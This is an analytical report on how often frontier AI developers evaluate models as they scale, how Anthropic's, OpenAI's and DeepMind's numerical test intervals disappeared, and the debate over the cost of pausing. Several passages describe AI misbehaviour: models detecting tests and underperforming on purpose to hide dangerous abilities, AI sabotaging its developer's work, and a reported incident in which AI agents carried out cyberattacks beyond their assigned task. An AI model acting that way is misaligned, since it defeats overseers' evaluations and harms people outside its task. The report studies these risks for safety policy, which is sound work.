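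Suppose danger begins at 600 units of effective compute and the tests give a warning at 100. A model tested at 99 units passes, and the next test is due after a fourfold increase, at 396. That test gives the warning while the model is still a third below the dangerous level. The gap from 100 to 600 is about 1.3 fourfold steps, so at least one test has to fall inside it.

The margin between 396 and 600 units lets training continue while the testers work, but it can run out quickly. At a steady rate, a run that took 60 days to reach 396 units would reach 594 after another 30 days, while one that took 120 days would reach only 495.

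If a test gave a warning and the necessary safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and consider deleting them. Anthropic expected to need smaller steps as the risks grew and suggested testing at every doubling.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

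With a sixfold buffer like Anthropic's, testing at every doubling would guarantee at least two tests between the warning and the dangerous level. Testing at every sixfold increase would guarantee only one, which could come just as the model reached the dangerous level.

### How the numbers disappeared

In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but extended the three-month testing interval to six months and dropped the sixfold buffer. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month rule had led teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods.

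Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that its latest evaluations before the change finished three days late, and that the company thought the delay had improved them. In one area of risk, it had not designed the tests to establish a sixfold buffer, because it could not confidently predict the buffer with its methods. This was a serious gap in the original scheme, since a buffer protects people only if someone can estimate how much more compute separates the warning from the danger.

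Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) compared each model with the last one that had been fully tested. A new full evaluation was due if effective compute had risen fourfold or six months of improvements had accumulated. Two successive threefold increases would therefore count as a ninefold increase, so a developer could not avoid the trigger by taking many small steps.

If a model was just below a dangerous level, the official in charge of Anthropic's policy had discretion to limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. Drug trials that use accelerated titration also slow down after a warning, but their rules require it.

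Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and removed the compute trigger. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis in two situations:

- It releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public.
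- It decides that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of high-stakes misalignment (roughly, an AI system sabotaging its developer's work) or automated research. It then has 30 days to publish.

The company still tests individual models and publishes the results in system cards. But the policy no longer sets a numerical limit on how far it can scale between tests, and "significantly" leaves a lot of room for judgement.

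OpenAI and Google DeepMind also stopped using numbers to set the step between evaluations. OpenAI's April 2025 framework applied to new or updated systems that could plausibly reach one of its danger thresholds. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind promised regular evaluations of its most powerful models, and of any model that seemed exceptionally more capable than earlier ones.

### Six months at a faster pace

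When tests are scheduled by calendar, faster progress allows a bigger step between them. Anthropic gives the example of a hypothetical developer that triples both its compute and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, so its effective compute grows ninefold a year. If the pace doubled, it would grow 81-fold a year. The table shows how much effective compute grows between two tests.

| Interval | Growth at 9x a year | Growth at 81x a year |
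|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.7x | 3x |
| Six months | 3x | 9x |

Even six months of growth stays below the old fourfold limit at the slower pace, but at the faster pace it is more than double that limit and also exceeds the old sixfold buffer.

The faster column may be closer to Anthropic's current situation. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR found in November that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR may have measured progress differently, so the table doesn't estimate Anthropic's actual growth. But it does show why a developer should shorten the calendar interval between evaluations when its research speeds up. Anthropic's extra analyses help only if the company notices that a model is significantly riskier.

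### What an evaluation costs

Developers have published more about how long evaluations take than about what they cost. In 2025, Anthropic wanted to finish the full tests and decide what to do within about a month of a model reaching the trigger. The tests had to include elicitation, which means trying to get the best possible performance from the model. Testers had to use versions without safety training, because that training might hide what the model could do, and to allow for the tools and extra training that a realistic attacker would use.

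Expert time is probably the scarcest resource. For models at its next risk level, Anthropic expected experts to spend at least "many dozens of hours" on each subject trying to get dangerous help past the model's safeguards. It also considered controlled experiments comparing people with and without access to the model.

Writing up the results takes work as well. The analysis of misalignment alone takes up more than 65 pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). When the company uses outside reviewers for a Risk Report, it asks them to comment within 30 days.

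Automated tests are much cheaper. In 2025, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues reported running 21,730 trials of AI agents, across nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, or less than $2 a trial. These were tests of general skills such as coding and web navigation, so they don't show what it costs to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

Computing power is a smaller part of the problem. Anthropic's original method used about 1% of a model's compute for elicitation. The next table applies that figure and the step-count formula from the first section to a hundredfold scale-up. It assumes that each evaluation takes a month and that the developer also tests the final model.

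| Step size | Steps by formula | Evaluations | Months of testing | Elicitation compute, as share of final model's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 2.6 | 3 | 3 | 1.4% |
| Fourfold | 3.3 | 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| Twofold | 6.6 | 7 | 7 | 2.3% |
| 20% | 25.3 | 26 | 26 | 6.7% |

Going from fourfold to twofold steps adds three evaluations but only about half a percentage point of compute, because the extra evaluations are mostly on smaller models. The main burden is three more months of work for the testers. If training stops during each evaluation, the programme also finishes three months later.

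If training continues during testing, the delay largely disappears, but the testers may not keep up. At ninefold growth a year, a hundredfold scale-up takes about 25 months, and testing at every doubling would occupy one team for seven of those months. At 81-fold growth a year, the scale-up would take less than 13 months but still require seven months of testing.

Starting with simple tests can reduce this work. The 2023 policy let testers begin with a multiple-choice exam, for example, and go on to harder tests only if the model did well. This suits models far from any danger. It works less well if the simple test measures the wrong skill. Similarly, in flight testing, rudder pulses failed to reveal flutter that small rockets later set off.

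### Why fourfold?

Critics asked why Anthropic had chosen a fourfold interval, since a model with three times the compute of the previous one could already be much more capable. The 2023 policy explains why the buffer should be larger than the interval, but it doesn't base either number on evidence about how quickly dangerous abilities develop.

The critics' example was less of a problem in 2023 than it might seem, because a model at three times the previous compute would still have been due for a test within three months. After the interval changed to six months, such a model could wait longer. Under the 2025 policy, a model below both triggers needed no further testing unless the official in charge asked for it.

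Testing at every doubling would have caught the critics' model. But Anthropic's experience with the three-month rule suggests that testing more often can make the tests worse. If a rushed team misses an ability that a careful team would have found, the smaller step has made the programme less safe. More testers could solve this, although experts in subjects such as biological weapons are hard to find.

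A compromise is to test more often as models become more capable, which puts the effort where overshoot would do the most harm. Anthropic's suggestion of twofold steps at higher risk levels follows this logic, as does its later option to limit training near a threshold. The weakness of this approach is that the developer must know when a model is getting close to a threshold.

Some people who favour a legal cap on training compute have proposed raising it continuously, or in small weekly or monthly steps. A cap that rose ninefold a year would go up by about 4% a week or 20% a month, so no single increase would allow a large jump in capability.

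Small increases could also reduce the pressure to rush. If a cap rises fourfold on one date, a company that passes its tests late loses a lot, so its managers have a strong reason to hurry the testers. If the cap rises by 4% each week, a company that misses one increase loses little.

The difficulty is that nobody can complete a month-long evaluation every week. Regulators could allow several evaluations to overlap, but then the results would always describe an older model. As in accelerating flight tests, the real step is the growth that takes place before anyone can act on a result:

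effective step = (yearly growth factor)^(delay in years)

With a delay of one month, the effective step is 1.2 at ninefold growth and 1.4 at 81-fold growth. Both are far below four, so a continuously rising cap could limit overshoot very well, provided regulators could stop the rise as soon as a test gave a bad result. Starting a new test every week would require at least four evaluation teams working at once.

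A less labor-intensive version would run automated tests at every small increase and full evaluations at larger intervals, with an extra full evaluation whenever the automated tests showed something new. That would keep most of the protection against overshoot without having experts repeat the same work every week.

### Is compute the right unit?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute is a poor guide to risk. She pointed out that newer small models often outperform much larger, older ones because better data and training methods can make up for less compute. She expected the relationship between compute and risk to keep changing, so a compute limit set today could soon cover the wrong models.

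Hooker mainly criticised fixed legal thresholds, such as the 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act. Her argument applies less strongly to a developer's own intervals, which compare each model with the one before. A fourfold increase in compute means roughly the same thing from one model to the next as long as the methods stay similar, but not when the developer finds a much better method.

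Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in the same year, arguing that compute is easy to measure, that developers can estimate it before training starts, and that it tends to rise with capability. They saw it as a first filter for choosing which models need closer attention, and did not claim that it measures risk directly. Their defence is reasonable because regulators need a rule that works before a model exists.

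Effective compute addresses part of Hooker's criticism by counting better algorithms, but unlike raw compute, it can't be measured before training starts. Anthropic's 2025 policy defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as the improvement in performance that would come from using K times as much compute on the old model. The company called the measurement an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

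Effective compute has become harder to use as a unit, partly because of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. This usually happens after pretraining, the main stage of training. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, but it had no good measure of later improvements, so it counted them in months.

The other is inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer a question. A model can often do better without further training by reasoning for longer or trying several times. If it solves a problem in 10% of attempts, ten independent attempts have about a 65% chance of solving it at least once. An attacker who can recognise the right answer therefore gets most of the benefit of a better model.

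Testers can miss this. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had not used basic techniques of this kind, including best-of-N (generating several answers and keeping the best). It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

A developer could also treat each major change in method as a separate step. OpenAI did this in 2023 with its rule about algorithmic breakthroughs. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic now assesses the safety of significant algorithmic advances before using them in training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed a law that would make companies assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. Rules like these don't need a unit of step size, but they also don't limit how much more capable each new model can be.

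Compute seems most useful as a backstop. A rule that required tests after a fourfold increase in compute, a major new method or a surprising result, whichever came first, would catch more than any one of these triggers alone.

### Smooth progress and sudden abilities

An interval between evaluations gives enough warning only if dangerous abilities don't appear too abruptly. In 2024, Anthropic accepted losing its sixfold buffer partly because it believed capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Its August 2026 report lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its analysis of misalignment.

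Both may be right, because steady improvement can look sudden in a test. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in language models' abilities came from how researchers scored the tests. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, a model can get steadily better at each part of a problem and still score close to zero for a long time.

Suppose a model must get all 50 steps of a task right, and every fourfold increase in effective compute halves its error rate per step.

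| Effective compute | Error rate per step | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 5% | 8% |
| 16 | 2.5% | 28% |
| 64 | 1.25% | 53% |

In 2023, Anthropic set one of its danger levels at a 50% success rate on a set of tasks related to a model surviving and copying itself without human help. If the tasks were like this one, a team testing at every fourfold increase would see scores of 8% at 4 units and 28% at 16 before the model crossed that level. A team that went straight from 4 units to 64 would see the score jump from 8% to 53%.

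If testers treat a 10% success rate as the first sign of trouble, the warning gap is about 1.7 fourfold steps, which is just enough for at least one warning. With sixteenfold steps, the gap would be less than one step, and the team could miss the warning.

Better measurement would help here, as it does in flutter testing. The error rate per step halves each time, so a team that tracked it could see the trend from the first test and extend it to the next model. This is a good reason to score partial progress as well as finished tasks. The forecast would still fail if a new training method suddenly removed the errors that had limited the model.

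AI evaluations also have a problem that drug trials and flight tests do not, because an AI model might recognise that it is being tested and perform badly on purpose. Anthropic raised this possibility for advanced models in 2023, and warned in its 2026 policy that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. If a model hid an ability until it was already dangerous, evaluators would have no warning, and testing more often in the same way would not give them any.

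Developers may therefore have to act on forecasts before an evaluation gives a clear warning. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes a November financial filing in which Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for its newest model, dated one day earlier, Anthropic had said that the model itself did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

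Flight testers also act on forecasts when they extend a damping trend, but they can check each forecast by flying a few knots faster. Anthropic's next check comes with a new model, so it is more important to act on the forecast before training that model.

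## The argument over the cost of slower AI scaling

A developer that acts on a forecast has to hold off training its next model while it improves its safeguards. Critics of caution say this waiting does harm of its own, for four main reasons:

- People who would have benefited from better AI die or go without it.
- Less careful rivals take the lead.
- Hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, so the next step is larger.
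- Developers and the public learn things from real use that tests cannot teach them.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out the first argument mathematically and includes versions of the other three in a long list of ways a pause could backfire.

### People who die while they wait

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a safe superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without it, the disease eventually will, and a patient who waits for a better surgeon may die first.

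His model counts only people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch they would keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives them about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch lengthens the average life whenever

(1 − chance that it kills everyone) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%, so the argument depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure.

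If waiting makes the launch safer, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where

- p is the risk of catastrophe from launching today.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk.
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, which makes r about 0.105. The best delay is then 8.1 months, and the risk at launch is 18.6%. Beyond that point, each further year of safety work would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points, but a similar share of people who would have lived through a successful launch would die before it happened. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years, the time needed to bring the risk down to the same 18.6%.

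The table applies Bostrom's assumptions to other delays, starting from a risk of 20%.

| Delay | Risk at launch | People who die before launch | Average years of life left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0% | 1,120 |
| 8.1 months | 18.6% | 1.7% | 1,121 |
| 2 years | 16.2% | 4.9% | 1,118 |
| 5 years | 11.8% | 11.8% | 1,094 |
| 10 years | 7.0% | 22.1% | 1,023 |

The last column barely changes over the first few years. Waiting five years instead of eight months shortens existing people's expected lifespan by about 2% and lowers the risk of extinction by nearly 7 percentage points. Anyone who gives much weight to future generations, whom the model leaves out, would probably prefer the longer wait. Bostrom notes at the start of his online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the best timing overall depends on factors the paper doesn't cover.

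An earlier model also suggests that the acceptable risk depends on whose interests count. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

The 8.1-month figure also depends on a simplified, constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% of people a year. The real rate is about 0.8%, since 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year out of 8 billion people. It is lower because most people alive now will die decades from now. With a death rate of 0.8%, the same formula gives a delay of almost 11 years. With 1%, to allow for people aging while they wait, it gives more than eight years. These recalculations are this report's own. They suggest that, for this starting risk and rate of safety progress, the model supports a delay of years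 rather than months.

Bostrom's other adjustments can lengthen or shorten the best delay. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the best delay in the 20% case rises from 8.1 months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best choice is to launch immediately.

He advises moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing before using it widely. Time spent then would improve safety more than time spent earlier, because researchers would learn the most about safety once they had the real system to study. Accelerated titration follows a similar plan, with large steps far from the limit and small ones near it. But cancer investigators can use side effects to judge when to slow down, while an AI developer may not know that its latest model is close to the limit.

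### Economic growth and the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) weighs the higher incomes AI could bring against the risk that it causes human extinction. He asks how long a society should use an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same extinction risk every year.

In a simple example with illustrative numbers, a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units of welfare. AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year, which adds 0.1 units each year, but it also has a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. At first the expected loss from that risk is 0.06 units a year (1% of 6), so the growth is worth it. The expected loss rises as life gets better, because people have more to lose. After 40 years, life is worth 10 units, the expected loss equals the gain from growth, and the society should stop. By then its income has risen 55-fold, and it has run a 33%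 chance of extinction.

The example uses a standard assumption about how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer (a relative risk aversion of 1). If extra money loses value faster (a relative risk aversion of 2), the society should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% rather than 1%, the society should never start under either assumption.

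Bostrom's summary of Jones's results fits this pattern. Jones finds that the best length of time depends heavily on how fast extra income loses its value, and that people should accept far more risk if AI also lengthens their lives. The case for haste therefore depends less on how rich AI could make people than on whether it would greatly extend their lives, which is also harder to check in advance.

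Models like these can be fragile. In *The AI Dilemma*, Houlden (2024) summarised Jones's paper for non-economists and extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 he reported that his code had mistakenly settled on answers that were the best only among nearby options. In the corrected results, a pause was worthwhile in some cases.

### Less careful rivals

The argument about rivals holds only if competitors are close behind the leader, would keep going when the leader slows down, and are less careful than the leader. It must also matter who develops more capable AI first.

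The first of these is probably true. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote that the top US companies are seldom more than a few months ahead of one another, or more than six months to a year ahead of Chinese developers. He therefore called a six-week delay "very substantial".

Six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead over another US company, but only 12 to 23% of a lead of six to 12 months over China. The companies most likely to overtake during a short pause are therefore American, and US law could slow them down too. The argument is therefore stronger against a company pausing alone than against a national rule. But a pause of a year or more could use up the whole lead over China.

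Bostrom considers it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use its lead to work on safety. No government has to enforce such a pause, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks current leads are too small to allow much time for this.

The rivalry argument also weakens the argument about people dying while they wait, because the same pause can't cause the full harm described in both. If a rival builds the same system on the original date, the leader's pause doesn't delay any cures, so a pause can delay cures only if nobody overtakes the leader. About 7 million people die every six weeks at the current rate, but blaming a six-week pause for all of those deaths assumes that it delays the end of disease by the full six weeks.

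### A larger step after the pause

Bostrom warns that if developers stop training while hardware and algorithms keep improving, they may make a sudden leap when the pause ends. He thinks this could be riskier than steady progress.

The size of the leap depends on the length of the pause. Applying the growth rates from the previous section gives a rough upper limit on the leap, because this assumes that computing power and algorithms keep improving at full speed while nobody trains a large model.

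| Length of pause | Extra growth at 9x a year | Extra growth at 81x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.3x | 1.7x |
| Six months | 3x | 9x |
| One year | 9x | 81x |

Even at the faster pace, a six-week pause adds less than a doubling, so the next model would be only a slightly bigger jump than planned. A year-long pause is much more dangerous, because a developer that normally scales up fourfold at a time could then be able to scale up 36-fold or more.

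A developer with nine times as much effective compute available doesn't have to use it all at once. It could train a model at four times the old level, evaluate it, and then go on to nine times. That would require an extra training run and perhaps a month of testing. Companies in a race may not want to train the intermediate model, so a long pause would probably need to be followed by a rule limiting step size, such as a gradually rising compute cap.

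Anthropic's delay in late 2026, described below, left room for some of this build-up. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company continued its smaller research projects, which Amodei expected to make up for part of the lost time. If those projects produce better training methods, the next model will be less delayed but will improve more on the last one.

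### What only real use can teach

Bostrom also points out that a pause would deprive the world of a chance to learn from weaker AI systems and adapt to them before stronger ones arrive. This assumes that weaker systems fail in ways that are informative and not too harmful, and that their failures resemble those of stronger ones.

The V-22's history supports part of the argument. Only flight tests showed how little warning pilots would get and how they could recover. But test pilots learned this at a safe height, so developers can learn a lot from real conditions without putting ordinary users at risk. Releasing an AI model to a few monitored users could serve the same purpose.

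Developers can also keep learning from the models they already have. Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" when he argued for slowing down. If he is right, a pause in training bigger models would give researchers more time to understand one generation before the next replaced it.

*RSPs are pauses done right* (Evan Hubinger, 2023) replies more generally to the complaint that caution costs too much. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic and helped draft its Responsible Scaling Policy, favours evaluation-gated scaling, in which a developer may continue only if its evaluations show that this is safe. The developer stops when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability and resumes once it meets set safety targets.

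Hubinger argues that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of when it should end, so they should write that condition into a policy. Such a policy is a small burden at first, since the strictest rules apply only to future models, and only if AI becomes dangerous.

It is hard to know when it is safe to resume. Hubinger distinguishes tests of what a model can do if it tries from tests of what it would try to do. He thinks careful engineering can make the first kind reliable, but nobody yet knows how to do this for the second. For models powerful enough to take control from people, he wants developers to stop until they understand what happens inside the model well enough to rule out hidden intentions. Under his plan, a policy that otherwise causes little delay could lead to a very long pause.

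Readers who replied to Hubinger's post thought he was too optimistic. One complained that existing policies were vague and let companies break their promises if a reckless competitor was about to win. Another said that passing every known test would not rule out dangers nobody had imagined, and warned that companies might reinterpret the rules when it mattered and continue.

That warning now looks fairly accurate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still test their models, but all three have dropped their numerical intervals between evaluations. Hubinger also hoped that governments would turn voluntary policies into law, and at the end of November 2026 Amodei was still asking Congress to do so. Gating can limit the losses from caution only if developers keep the checkpoints they set.

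### The calls to slow down in 2026

The dispute became much more public in September 2026, when Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he changed his mind because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and because, in a recent incident, AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their task. Employees of frontier AI companies also published an open letter on pacing.

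Amodei did not ask companies to stop training models. He proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with other countries, without letting China overtake them.

Amodei hoped that slowing down would give researchers "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability, and said that this could greatly reduce the danger. That depends on how fast safety research moves. Two years would bring a 20% risk down to about 16% if research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, and to 5% if research halves it each year. At the faster rate, the recommended wait in Bostrom's model is 2.6 years, which is longer than Amodei hoped for, so the two men disagree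 less than their essays might suggest.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed that developers needed to pace frontier AI development, and that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks.

But agreeing to go slower did not immediately slow anyone down. Less than two months after Amodei's essay, METR found that Anthropic had doubled its pace. ABC News covered the finding in early November in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

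In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued that developers' choices change the odds of disaster from building AI, whereas the odds in a dice roll are fixed. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no safety incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if its security and alignment work had not progressed enough by January.

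According to UA.News, dozens of Anthropic engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to working on security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Anthropic had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and was training sensitive models on isolated computers to make theft harder. Freedom Bunker reports that it had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

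Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Amodei's main concern was instead how fast AI advances.

### What the delay cost, and who can check

Nobody has published a good estimate of what the delay cost Anthropic. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes the prospectus Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. In it, the company said it had recently delayed pretraining by more than a month, and warned that safety measures could cost it revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. When the delay made headlines on 30 November, the shares rose about 7%. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, which may explain some of the rise, but investors evidently did not see a six-week delay as a disaster.

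An earlier delay may have set Anthropic back more. Amodei said in October that the company had withheld its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay was almost three times as long as the minimum announced in November, and it kept a finished model off the market.

Tech Trenches also objects that outsiders can't verify the pause, because they never saw the original start date and won't see the real one. The author still believes that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The objection is a good argument for Amodei's embedded evaluators, because a company that can prove it has slowed down gives its rivals a better reason to do the same.

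Some of those rivals kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, who objects that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who would regulate it. Le Pogam also thinks expensive rules would help established companies keep out new ones.

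Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, instead criticises Amodei's essay for asserting, without much argument, that AI will turn out very well if everyone does their job.

Amodei's proposed speed limit would give people time to study each new model, but it would not by itself limit the size of the next step. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Even if training took no time, the longer wait would allow at most four to six generations of AI-built models a year. But if each generation matched a fourfold increase in effective compute, four generations in a year would amount to a 256-fold increase.

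### Are people waiting for AI like undertreated patients?

Bostrom compares humanity to a surgical patient, and Amodei has reportedly compared frontier models to airplanes, which must pass tests before being sold. The comparison with phase I cancer trials that follows is original to this report.

The complaint about undertreated patients is persuasive partly because the person who takes the risk has agreed to it and may benefit. A cancer patient can decide that a small chance of a response is worth the risk. Most people whom a dangerous AI system could harm have not agreed to the risk, and not all of them would accept it if asked.

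Under Bostrom's formula, the best launch date can differ widely between people with different life expectancies. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, someone with eight years left to live should want to launch immediately, and would do so at any risk below about 54%. Someone with 60 years left should wait about four years, until the risk is down to 13%. A launch date that suits one is a bad gamble for the other. Bostrom recognises this conflict and thinks that giving priority to the worst off, many of whom are old or ill, favours an earlier date.

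But people don't always want what is best for them according to the formula. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, and he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

Healthy young people are more like the volunteers in the TGN1412 and BIA 10-2474 trials, who had no disease for the drug to treat, though those volunteers, unlike the young people, had agreed to take part. Bostrom would answer that everyone has a fatal condition, since everyone ages. That is true, but a person with decades left can wait for a safer treatment more easily than most phase I patients, who don't have the time.

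A second difference is how far the harm can spread. A dose that is too high injures the few patients who took it, and investigators stop before anyone else gets it. The disaster Bostrom models would harm everyone alive. No later group could benefit from what investigators learned, so the usual justification for accepting some harm during escalation does not apply.

Lesser harms are easier to contain, provided the developer can withdraw the model. The developer can switch off its own copies but can't recall stolen ones. Besides reducing the chance of an accident, Anthropic's work on protecting its models during the delay therefore makes it more likely that stopping after a bad result will work, as it does in a drug trial.

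Flight testing also separates the test from the public. Test crews accept a risk that passengers do not, and they fly in controlled airspace. AI developers can restrict a new model to their own staff, but the model can sometimes still affect people outside the company. The incident that worried Amodei in September involved agents whose attacks went beyond their assigned work.

That incident does suggest that AI can show warning signs before it causes its most serious harm. Amodei wanted to slow down in response, much as cancer investigators do when they see a mild side effect. He also thought that within six to 12 months, powerful misaligned agents might be able to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

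If he was right, the warning gap is narrow. At ninefold growth a year, effective compute rises between threefold and ninefold in that time. The lower figure is close to the median for drugs in Simon and colleagues' trials, where the dose roughly tripled between moderate and unacceptable toxicity. But cancer investigators using 40% steps would pass through about three dose levels during a threefold increase. A developer taking fourfold steps would cross the gap in 0.8 to 1.6 steps, and might get only one more chance to notice a problem, or none.

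People also lose different things by waiting in the two cases. A patient whose other therapies have failed may go untreated for three weeks on a very low dose. People waiting for the next Claude could still use the current models, and Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had released two new ones on 9 November, three weeks before it announced the delay. They went without the next model's improvements for a matter of weeks. Any medical benefit from those improvements would usually take much longer to reach them, since new treatments still have to go through clinical trials.

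The complaint applies better to finished models that a developer holds back, as Anthropic did with Mythos. People are then going without a useful product that already exists, so the developer should be able to say what danger it is preventing and what would allow it to release the model. It could also give early access to groups that have much to gain and could do little harm, such as hospitals or teams that repair security flaws. This would work like backfilling in a cancer trial: more people would benefit, and the developer would learn from them while deciding whether to go further.
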